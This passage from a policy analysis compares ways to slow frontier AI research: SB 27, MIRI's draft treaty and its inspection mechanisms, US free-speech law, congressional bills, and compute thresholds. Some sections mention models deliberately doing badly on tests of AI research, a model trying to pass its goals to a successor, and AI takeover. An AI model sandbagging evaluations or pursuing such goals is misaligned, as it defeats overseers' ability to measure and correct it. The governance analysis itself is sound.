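Mowshowitz expects some critics to call the bill regulatory capture, meaning a law that protects the companies it supposedly restrains. He rejects this complaint because the bill restricts only the largest developers and would put them at a disadvantage. Smaller companies could use the newest models for research without waiting. He endorses SB 27 but says he would not have supported it a year ago, for fear that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively.

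China is the harder problem. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a waiting period delayed the later milestone in Lifland's modeling by three and a half to five months, it could use up from about 30 to more than 80 percent of that lead. This assumes Chinese companies would keep their current pace. They might slow down too, since they rely partly on American models and methods. But a Chinese company that gained access to a new American model could use it for research before its developer did. The case for a waiting period is therefore stronger if developers also improve their security and control who can use their models.

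Congress might block a state law before any of this can be tested. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Amodei opposes such broad preemption and argues, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

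California's own procedures are a more immediate obstacle. The session begins in earnest on January 4, which leaves 87 days before SB 27's first deadline. New state laws ordinarily take effect the following January (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). For a law to take effect sooner, legislators usually need to include an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote, or use another route such as the budget. On the ordinary schedule, companies would not have to observe any waiting period before January 2028.

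## The case for restricting research directly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thinks governments must limit AI research as well as the chips it runs on. Its researchers want to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They expect it to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But AI improves through better algorithms and data as well as more compute, so progress will continue if governments limit only compute.

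Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for restricting research directly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To hold capabilities where they are, officials would have to lower the size limit on unmonitored chip clusters just as fast. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below one H100 in three years, and officials would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it would be wrong in any case.

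Steady progress would give officials some warning, but a sudden advance might not. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also find a very different approach to AI that needs few chips, and the chip rules would then have little effect.

*The Closing Window*, whose author also works at MIRI, argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That estimate assumes rules based on training thresholds. A cap on research compute, like the one Dean and Larsen propose, would also slow the search for better algorithms, so it might work for longer, but it would still have little effect on the research that needs the least compute.

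### The draft treaty

The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body would write the detailed rules and coordinate inspections. Scher and colleagues consider China essential because an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

The rules for training depend on total compute:

| Size of training run | Rule |
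|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 took 38 times as much compute as the upper limit allows. Companies could keep running their existing models but couldn't use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

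Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility where inspectors could check its use. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so people with undeclared chips couldn't easily complete a prohibited run. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onward and normally refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty.

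The treaty would leave research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, unrestricted as long as it didn't make AI more capable in general. It would restrict work on much better or cheaper training methods for general-purpose AI, and on ways to train a model across many small sites that escape monitoring. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. The technical body would divide restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and make it available for review, and prevent "prohibited" research.

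Coalition members couldn't fund, publish or teach prohibited research, or host it in their data centers. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change what was prohibited, so a project that was legal one day might have to stop the next. The change would lapse after 30 days without the coalition's approval.

The list of approved methods connects the research rules to the chip rules. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code for a medium-sized training run, they would have evidence of illegal research. A team that discovered a better method in secret would therefore struggle to use it on any large cluster that inspectors knew about.

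The draft treaty lets companies keep running existing models partly because, in August 2025, those models didn't seem capable enough to contribute much to the creation of superintelligence. That assumption now looks outdated. Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control how people used models as well as how they trained them. METR's November 2026 finding, which attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI doing research, suggests that this point has arrived or is close. Controlling use would make the treaty much harder to apply, because a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train can run on only a few.

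### What inspectors would look at

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, the treaty's lead author, lists 28 mechanisms for checking whether countries are complying and sorts them by target. He does not specify which research to ban.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers; interviews with researchers |
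| Organizations that have declared themselves | 12 | AI software that reads their code; resident auditors |
| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for new methods in training code; checks on what running models are doing |
| The spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; securing algorithms and data |

Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. A US program for reporting financial fraud offers a precedent for rewarding whistleblowers. It gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the government collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher would also consider asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

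Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would have to declare themselves to inspectors, since their permitted work would resemble the banned kind. Software could examine their code, experiment logs and research documents and report only apparent violations, so inspectors wouldn't see the rest. The United States already stations full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants, and the treaty could similarly place auditors inside AI companies.

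Inspectors could review the requests sent to models on declared chips, and the models' answers, to see whether anyone is using a model for banned research. The last group of mechanisms would try to keep such models from existing or spreading. For example, a rule might limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data, but that would also make the model worse at programming for everyone else, a serious drawback in a general-purpose system. Scher notes that these last three mechanisms, along with two others on the list, would give countries more confidence that violations were unlikely but wouldn't verify compliance in the usual sense.

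The number of people to monitor looks manageable. Scher and colleagues estimated that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Counting everyone with basic technical knowledge of AI would bring the total to tens of millions, but Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable figure for the researchers who matter to frontier development. Governments might pay some of them to do other work. In the 1990s, an international center gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful research jobs for much the same reason.

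Most researchers would probably obey a ban. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, as people avoided prison and disgrace and investors took their money elsewhere. He calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people expect governments to enforce the law. If 50,000 people do this research now, the equivalent of 500 to 5,000 would remain. Scher and colleagues think only a few hundred people may be critical to frontier development, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on which researchers carried on.

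A ban would also have to cover research done by AI systems, which the threat of prison would not deter. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. Inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than people with fewer legal and moral objections, but copies of those systems would be harder to find.

The researchers might not need many chips either. Scher points to Barnett's finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations he studied. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable" because he knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. The draft treaty wouldn't require owners to declare such a cluster, since it would have only half the chips the limit allows. Inspectors would have to catch the people involved, or recognize the new method when someone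 tried it on a larger cluster.

### What American law allows

The United States would need domestic laws to carry out the treaty, and a treaty can't override the Constitution. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could contain restricted research partly through existing laws, including export controls, but those laws cover much less than the treaty would require.

The exclusion for published information covers anything the public can obtain and pass on without restriction. The exclusion for fundamental research covers only research of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must also intend to publish, and they can't have accepted limits on publishing for commercial or national security reasons.

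A professor who finds a method that cuts training compute by two thirds can publish it without an export license, and engineers in Beijing can use it the next day. If an OpenAI engineer finds the same method and the company keeps it secret, the government might be able to require the company to get a license before sharing it with foreign staff.

American staff could keep improving the method in any case. The company could also generally escape the restriction by publishing the method, which from MIRI's point of view would be worse than keeping it secret.

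Another law on Scher and colleagues' list, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, reaches further into research. The government can order a patent applicant not to publish, disclose or even use the invention, and it has issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. But it gets this power only when someone files an application, so the law doesn't cover a training method that a company protects as a trade secret instead.

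Nuclear law comes closest to what MIRI wants. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of atomic weapons counts as "restricted data" unless the government releases it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone produces it, even someone working privately who has never seen a classified document. A similar rule for AI could cover a training method as soon as an engineer thought of it.

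The courts have never settled whether the nuclear rule is constitutional. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together without using classified documents. A federal judge blocked publication because of the danger that more countries would acquire the bomb. About six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case before any higher court had ruled on the question. The magazine then published the article.

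The judge's reasoning would be difficult to apply to AI algorithms. A hydrogen bomb design has almost no peaceful use, while a better training method might mostly make chatbots cheaper. To justify a similar order, the government would need to explain how publishing a particular method could lead to catastrophe. It might have a case if the method let anyone train a dangerous model at home. It would probably lose if the method were an ordinary efficiency gain, even though MIRI's argument depends partly on many such gains adding up.

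The US government fared worse in a dispute over encryption software, which it treated as a military product for export purposes until 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student who had written an encryption program, sued after officials told him he needed a license to publish it. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. An appeals court panel sided with Bernstein in 1999, but the court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules, and the lawsuit ended without a final decision on them.

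In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges added that courts should consider what a program does when they decide how far the government may regulate it. The ruling leaves room for rules about running code but makes it hard to ban a paper that explains the code.

Much of the draft treaty would be permissible under a distinction between regulating conduct and regulating speech. A limit on training runs, for example, regulates what people do with computers. But the ban on publishing and teaching prohibited research regulates speech because of its content, which American courts rarely allow. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start with the publication and funding of research. Publication is probably the worst place to start in the United States, but funding is a sensible one because a government has wide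 discretion over the research it pays for.

A law restricting unpublished AI experiments inside large companies would have better legal prospects than one restricting academic papers, because it would raise fewer free-speech problems. If a company wants to keep its methods secret, an order not to run certain experiments doesn't stop it from publishing anything. Governments already regulate experiments in other fields. American laboratories, for example, must register with the government to work with certain dangerous pathogens. The line between experiments and speech isn't perfectly clear in AI, since researchers experiment by writing code and discuss their ideas with colleagues. But a law on company experiments would cover much of the research that matters, because frontier developers keep many of their best methods secret.

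Officials would have to see unpublished research to regulate it. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, warn that even monitoring chips raises questions about privacy, trade secrets and who can be trusted with the information. They recommend collecting as little as possible, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold. Inspectors enforcing a research ban would need to know much more, including which methods a company was testing. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government might owe compensation if it revealed them. Scher's proposal to let software read the code and report only violations would reduce this problem, if companies and inspectors both trusted the software.

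### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Some members of Congress want a ban without waiting for a treaty. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as a permanent ban on AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold, covering AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

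The bill would also pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing such systems and get approval before deploying them, as Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

A separate ban on "precursor" traits would affect research more directly. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or use a system with any of six traits, even inside a company. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include the ability to deceive people and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

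This ban would apply regardless of how many chips a model needed, so a company couldn't avoid it by training a smaller one. But unlike the MIRI treaty, it restricts kinds of AI rather than kinds of research. Someone who found a better training algorithm without building a banned system would apparently not violate it. The bill would restrict that work only if it counted as advanced AI development during the pause or needed the new department's approval afterwards.

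The bill may be stricter than the treaty on existing models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors said today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI." If so, the ban on possession would make those models illegal, whereas the MIRI treaty would let companies keep running them. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. These statements are hard to reconcile with the precursor ban if the general-purpose models that doctors and scientists want to use can also do AI research.

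Reason also objects that the bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A developer might commit a crime by ignoring a known risk that its next model would have a forbidden trait. Because developers often can't predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, some might have to stop developing larger models, which the sponsors would probably not consider a flaw.

Casar has since called for a narrower law. In early November, a day after METR published its estimate of how fast Anthropic was accelerating, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He later told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican support. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill. Reason found that this bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once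 and never defines it.

The effect of a narrower ban would depend on which AI systems it covered. If it covered any AI that helped to build better AI, engineers couldn't use a coding assistant to fix a training program. If it covered only models that built their successors without human involvement, a company could comply by having an employee approve each step, perhaps without understanding it. A waiting period avoids some of this difficulty because a broad definition would restrict companies less if they could use each model for research once the period ended.

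A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would try to measure the research without restricting it. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) track how AI contributes to building new AI. This would be useful even to supporters of a ban, who still need a workable definition of what they want to prohibit.

Some employees of AI companies support the September bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the issue seriously but wanted "a more measured approach." President Trump has said he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI and wants the United States to win the race with China. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends,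 so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Liberty, abuse of power and lost benefits

A ban on research would interfere with people who have harmed nobody. Under MIRI's treaty, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers about their work and track their employment. A researcher's own government could supervise the interview, but many Americans would still object to answering Chinese officials' questions about their ideas.

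Scher and colleagues reply that failing to restrict research would eventually threaten liberty more. If people could train dangerous AI on a home computer, governments would have to monitor everyone's computers to stop it. Limits on a few tens of thousands of specialists might prevent that. This is a good argument if the limits work. If a small group found a way to train such AI at home anyway, governments might restrict researchers and still feel pressure to monitor home computers.

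Governments could also abuse the powers that a ban would give them. Scher lists political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance among the risks. A government might investigate a company it disliked, or decide that a critic's project had broken a secret limit. The Commerce Department's confidential order to Anthropic in June gives some reason to worry, since the administration acted without a published standard and with much narrower powers than a ban would provide.

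Scher and colleagues compare the treaty with what they expect without it. They think a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They would rather accept the risk of government abuse and reduce it by keeping powers narrow, sharing control among countries and requiring transparency. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. If it is decades away, or if many companies would share it, governments' new powers would be a more immediate danger than the one they were meant to prevent.

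The treaty's safeguards would also depend on two governments that have an interest in using its powers. The United States and China would each have a veto, so neither could expand the rules without the other's consent, apart from the temporary changes. But the vetoes would not protect American or Chinese researchers from their own governments. Independent courts could protect them better, at least in the United States, and so could published definitions of the banned research.

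Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would also give up useful capabilities and America's technological lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets. They try to limit the damage by allowing existing models, encouraging specialized research and making exceptions for larger training runs in fields such as medicine. These measures would preserve many of the benefits people already get from AI but fewer of the future ones, because a scientist might learn more from a better general-purpose model than from a specialized tool.

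The restrictions might last for decades, so the losses could be very large. Scher and colleagues still think the treaty would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 percent, and note that societies take strict precautions against much smaller risks in nuclear power. They prefer a long halt because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and governments could end the halt early if the problem turned out to be easy. Someone who accepts their estimate of the danger could reasonably agree, but someone who thinks the risk is far below 10 percent, or that AI companies can reduce it enough while they keep working, would have little reason to accept a ban with such large losses.

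## The case for regulating models and companies instead of computing power

A government could also regulate the results of the research instead of chips and algorithms. It could test what each model can do, or supervise the companies that build the most capable models, however much computing power they used. People who favor this approach think compute is the wrong thing to measure.

### Compute and risk since 2024

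Sara Hooker made this argument early, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted," as quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. One of her reasons was that a developer can make a finished model more capable without more training, for example by having it reason step by step or by generating many answers and keeping the best.

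OpenAI's reasoning models are strong evidence that limits based on training compute can miss capable models. In September 2024 the company released o1, which works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks the longer it thinks. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that even the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think o1-mini would almost certainly have escaped SB 1047, a California bill on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which the governor vetoed that same month. A few months later, OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

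Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared the benefit of reasoning to a 100,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. But *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) cautions that extra thinking time eventually stops helping, and that researchers must work hard to get past each plateau. Most of the compute might be wasted if a model like GPT-4 were given 100,000 times as much to answer a question.

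Some critics of thresholds underestimated how long pretraining would continue to matter. Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that progress through pretraining was ending, which would have removed much of the basis for training thresholds. But in November 2026 pretraining still mattered enough for Amodei to call a six-week delay in Anthropic's next run "very substantial."

A fixed threshold also tends to catch the strongest models eventually, because developers keep using more compute, but it catches many weaker models too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 81 models above 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Regulators with few technical staff could spend much of their time on models well behind the frontier.

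Hooker was therefore right that no fixed number of operations marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. Compute has been more useful as a rough guide to which companies are building the most capable models, since those companies still use enormous amounts of it.

Automated research makes a compute threshold harder to apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company that uses a model above the threshold to discover a better architecture, then uses that architecture to train a new model below the threshold. If the law covered the new model because of where its design came from, officials would have to decide how much of the discovery to credit to the older model and how much to people. They would face the same question when the new model helped to design another.

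### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by applying the law to companies. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Any work meant to produce general-purpose models with roughly human abilities or better counts as AI research and development.

Regulating companies based on their R&D spending would cover the many experiments that a training threshold misses. In 2024, OpenAI spent about five times the proposed trigger on R&D compute, but the final training runs for its released models cost only half the trigger amount.

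Regulating companies would let the law place duties on their research as well as their products. For example, a foreign government could steal a valuable, poorly guarded training method from a company and use it to train a powerful model. Rules about the company's own models wouldn't address the theft, but rules about the company could require better security.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest that companies report regularly on major new capabilities in any model they are training, storing or using. Between reports, companies might have to disclose major decisions, including the adoption of a new form of training or algorithmic design likely to make models much more capable. Such a law would cover a discovery made with very few chips, once the company decided to apply it. California's SB 53 requires no such disclosure.

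Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than like drugs. American law already regulates banks and insurers largely as companies. Their products change quickly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

They take no position on how strict the duties should be. A law might require only disclosure, or it might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or even constant inspection like that at nuclear plants. How much the law slowed research would depend on which duties it imposed.

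A company might try to avoid regulation by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and labor law by treating companies under common control as one. There are also so few frontier developers that an attempt would be easy to spot.

A startup that spent $20 million and found a much better training method would have no duties under the sample text. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large companies may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they say they have no "very good answer" to this. They suggest at least investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

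Spending is also a proxy, and research may get cheaper. Anthropic's AI agents needed only about $18,000 of compute for their experiment on supervising stronger models. If automation makes capabilities research similarly cheap, a company could do a lot of important work for less than $1 billion. Since much of the R&D budget pays for compute, the trigger is partly a compute threshold expressed in dollars. Its main advantage is that it covers a year of research instead of one model's training.

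### Testing what models can do

Capability tests are the most direct answer to Hooker's objection. If better methods let a company match Grok 4 with a model below California's computing threshold, the two models should still score about the same on a test of whether they can break into a computer network.

The timing of the test determines how much it affects research. Only a test before internal use would keep a company from using an untested model to develop the next one.

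In their August post, Lifland and colleagues also considered a capability limit on the models that companies use for AI research. Officials could set this limit using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A company could still sell a model above the limit but couldn't have it write training code or design experiments. Lifland and colleagues preferred a simpler version, which would let companies do research only with models at least nine months old.

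Neither rule would restrict what people discover for themselves, because officials could measure a new algorithm's effect on capability only after someone had trained a model with it. By then, the discovery might have spread.

The measurements are also less objective than they look. A reasoning model may fail a task if given a minute to think but succeed if given a day, so the result depends partly on the testers' budget. A company might also train its model to do badly on tests of AI research. Lifland and colleagues think auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks, which should bring out the hidden ability. They also suggest having AI systems search the company's work for signs of deception.

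Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that a law that applies only once a model shows a dangerous ability would give companies a reason not to look for one. The remedy is to require every large developer to test its models, whatever it expects to find, but then the law needs some other way to decide which developers count as large.

Someone also has to run the tests, and that could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the U.S. Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing might be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

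### Limiting the total risk

The fourth option, which Lifland and colleagues prefer, would limit risk directly. Several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as AI permanently taking control from people. The government would average the estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit, perhaps 1 percent a month.

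That figure comes from a pessimistic example. Lifland and colleagues suppose that, at full speed, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything would take 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. They suppose that regulation could reduce that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran an independent risk of 1 percent a month, the total risk would reach 40 percent after about 17 months and 66 percent after three years, so a longer slowdown would need a lower monthly limit.

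Lifland and colleagues admit that 1 percent is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and an airplane crash would do far less harm.

In principle, a risk limit covers research better than a rule about chips or a test of finished models. An assessor could account for a dangerous algorithm before anyone used it in a large training run. They could also ask what the company would do if its next model turned out more capable than expected, or if employees caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor.

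A risk limit would also reward safer research. Lifland and colleagues give the example of companies agreeing to use algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient. Each company would make ten times less progress with its allowance under a cap on research compute. Under a risk limit, the companies might be able to continue only because they had switched to the safer algorithms.

All of this depends on probabilities that nobody knows how to measure. If one assessor estimated the monthly risk at 0.2 percent and another at 3 percent, the average would be 1.6 percent and the company would have to change its plans. If both had estimated 0.2 percent, it could carry on, so the choice of assessors could matter more than anything the company did.

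Lifland and colleagues expect companies to press assessors for lower estimates, and they warn that a hostile government could misuse the system. They also worry that a monthly limit would encourage companies to reduce immediate dangers and neglect safety research that takes years to produce results. These are serious problems for a rule that could stop a company's research. It would be more sensible to start by requiring assessors to publish and defend their estimates, with no automatic consequences attached.

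### Three bills in Congress

Three federal proposals from late 2026 rely mainly on tests and supervision. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would check models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organizations | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards |
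| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before internal use or release, and government safety standards |

The FRONTIER Act shows that a law regulating models may still need a compute threshold. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the original July version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial modification. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* reports that the Commerce Department could have issued emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model even inside the company that made it. Such an order would have stopped any research that depended on the model, but only if the model's training exceeded the compute threshold or its developer was otherwise covered.

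Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn the informal approval process that followed the Anthropic order into a licensing system. Because approval comes before release, a company might still be able to use an unapproved model in its own research.

Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would affect research most. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft in early December. Because Maloy is a Republican, it is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. The act would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier development. Computing power is the most obvious input, so CAISI could apparently impose a research compute cap like the one Dean and Larsen propose.

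CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this requirement would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Much would depend on how CAISI defined "meaningful."

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. Even if Congress passed it at the start of January 2027, the delayed provisions would begin in July 2028, 14 months after the date by which Kokotajlo sees an even chance of fully automated AI research. States could act sooner, because the sponsors intend the federal rules to be what Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

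### The politics of slowing down

The power to limit growth in capabilities is an example of what Leicht calls a speed limit. He distinguishes speed limits from limits on inputs such as compute, and from safety gates, which are standards a company must meet before developing AI further. The SAFE AI Act could allow all three. Leicht would combine them in sequence, though he thinks practical problems make most ways of slowing AI almost unworkable today.

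Input limits appeal to people who would like companies to spend more of their compute on products. Leicht places David Sacks, the former White House adviser, in this group because Sacks doubts recursive self-improvement and would rather see companies build great products. Safety gates appeal more to people who think particular models are dangerous.

A speed limit might win over some people who oppose safety rules altogether. Leicht argues that slower progress would give legislators time to respond and let cybersecurity teams prepare for one generation of models before the next arrives. The limit might also spare the industry a much harsher crackdown. If politicians become alarmed before anyone has worked out a good method, he expects them to use a blunt one, such as shutting down a lab or ordering companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

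Leicht also thinks a speed limit could in practice ban the most extreme form of recursive self-improvement. That would avoid a difficulty with Casar's proposal, since the law wouldn't have to define self-improvement. A company would break the limit if its models improved too fast, however it had improved them.

But a speed limit applies to models, and researchers can make discoveries without immediately using them in a new model. Suppose the law let a company's best capability score rise by 10 points a year, and the company reached the limit in June. Its researchers could spend the rest of the year looking for better algorithms, testing them on small models and saving them for January. The company would obey the law while building up the kind of software overhang that worries Lifland. A cap on research compute would slow that buildup, which is a good reason to combine it with a speed limit.

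### Compute as a trigger

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept much of this criticism. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends a threshold only as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny," with a way to update the number. Heim and Koessler would also use compute as a first filter. They call it "misguided" to argue over whether capability thresholds are better, because the two kinds of threshold work together.

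A compute threshold gives a company no reason to avoid investigating its own model, unlike a law that applies only once a model shows a dangerous ability. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies for risk until government agencies can evaluate AI risks well.

How much the errors matter depends on what the threshold triggers. If a harmless model crosses a threshold for registration, its developer fills in some unnecessary paperwork. The mistake is much more serious if the developer can't use the model, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* says rules with that effect need careful analysis of costs and benefits. Hooker's criticism is therefore a much stronger argument against a compute-based prohibition than against a reporting rule.

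Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider laws that would apply to any company that crossed a threshold for either training or spending. Such a law would cover a company that spent billions of dollars on small experiments, as well as one that spent little on research but trained a very large model. It still wouldn't cover a small team that used a few chips to find a much better algorithm.

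## How much computing power a new algorithm takes

A small team with a few chips can escape any rule based on computing power, but this matters only if such teams make important discoveries. In July 2025, Barnett of MIRI made the first systematic attempt to find out whether they do.

### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett started with two open models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because their developers had described the training in detail. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in these models or their predecessors. For each one, he read the paper that introduced it and added up the compute for every model the researchers trained for that paper, including those trained only for comparison. Where he could, he also recorded the speed of the hardware they used.

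| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | Hardware in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of nearly all large language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.09 |
| ZeRO (2019) | Spreads a model's memory over many chips | Negligible | 51 |
| PTD-P (2021) | Combines three ways of splitting a training run among chips | Negligible | 485 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Show how to balance model size and training data | 1.05 × 10²³ | Unknown |
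| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a central step in the Transformer | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Reduces the memory a model needs when it runs | 1.56 × 10²³ | Unknown |

The Transformer's inventors trained their models on one machine with eight older Nvidia chips. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could repeat all the training in their paper in about 28 hours.

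Barnett found that about half of the 36 innovations would have fit under a limit equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, a little over 10²¹ FLOP. A limit of eight H100s would also have allowed about half. He concluded that caps on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need to combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

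Nine innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check that the result was as good without training a whole model. But several needed a lot of hardware for a short time. No limit on total FLOP would have blocked PTD-P, but a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out its inventors' experiments.

The finding that half would fit applies more to older research than to recent work. In Barnett's table, eight of the 36 innovations date from 2024, and all eight took more compute than GPT-2, with a median of about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. He found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36, and for none from 2024, so the result for eight H100s covers research only up to 2023.

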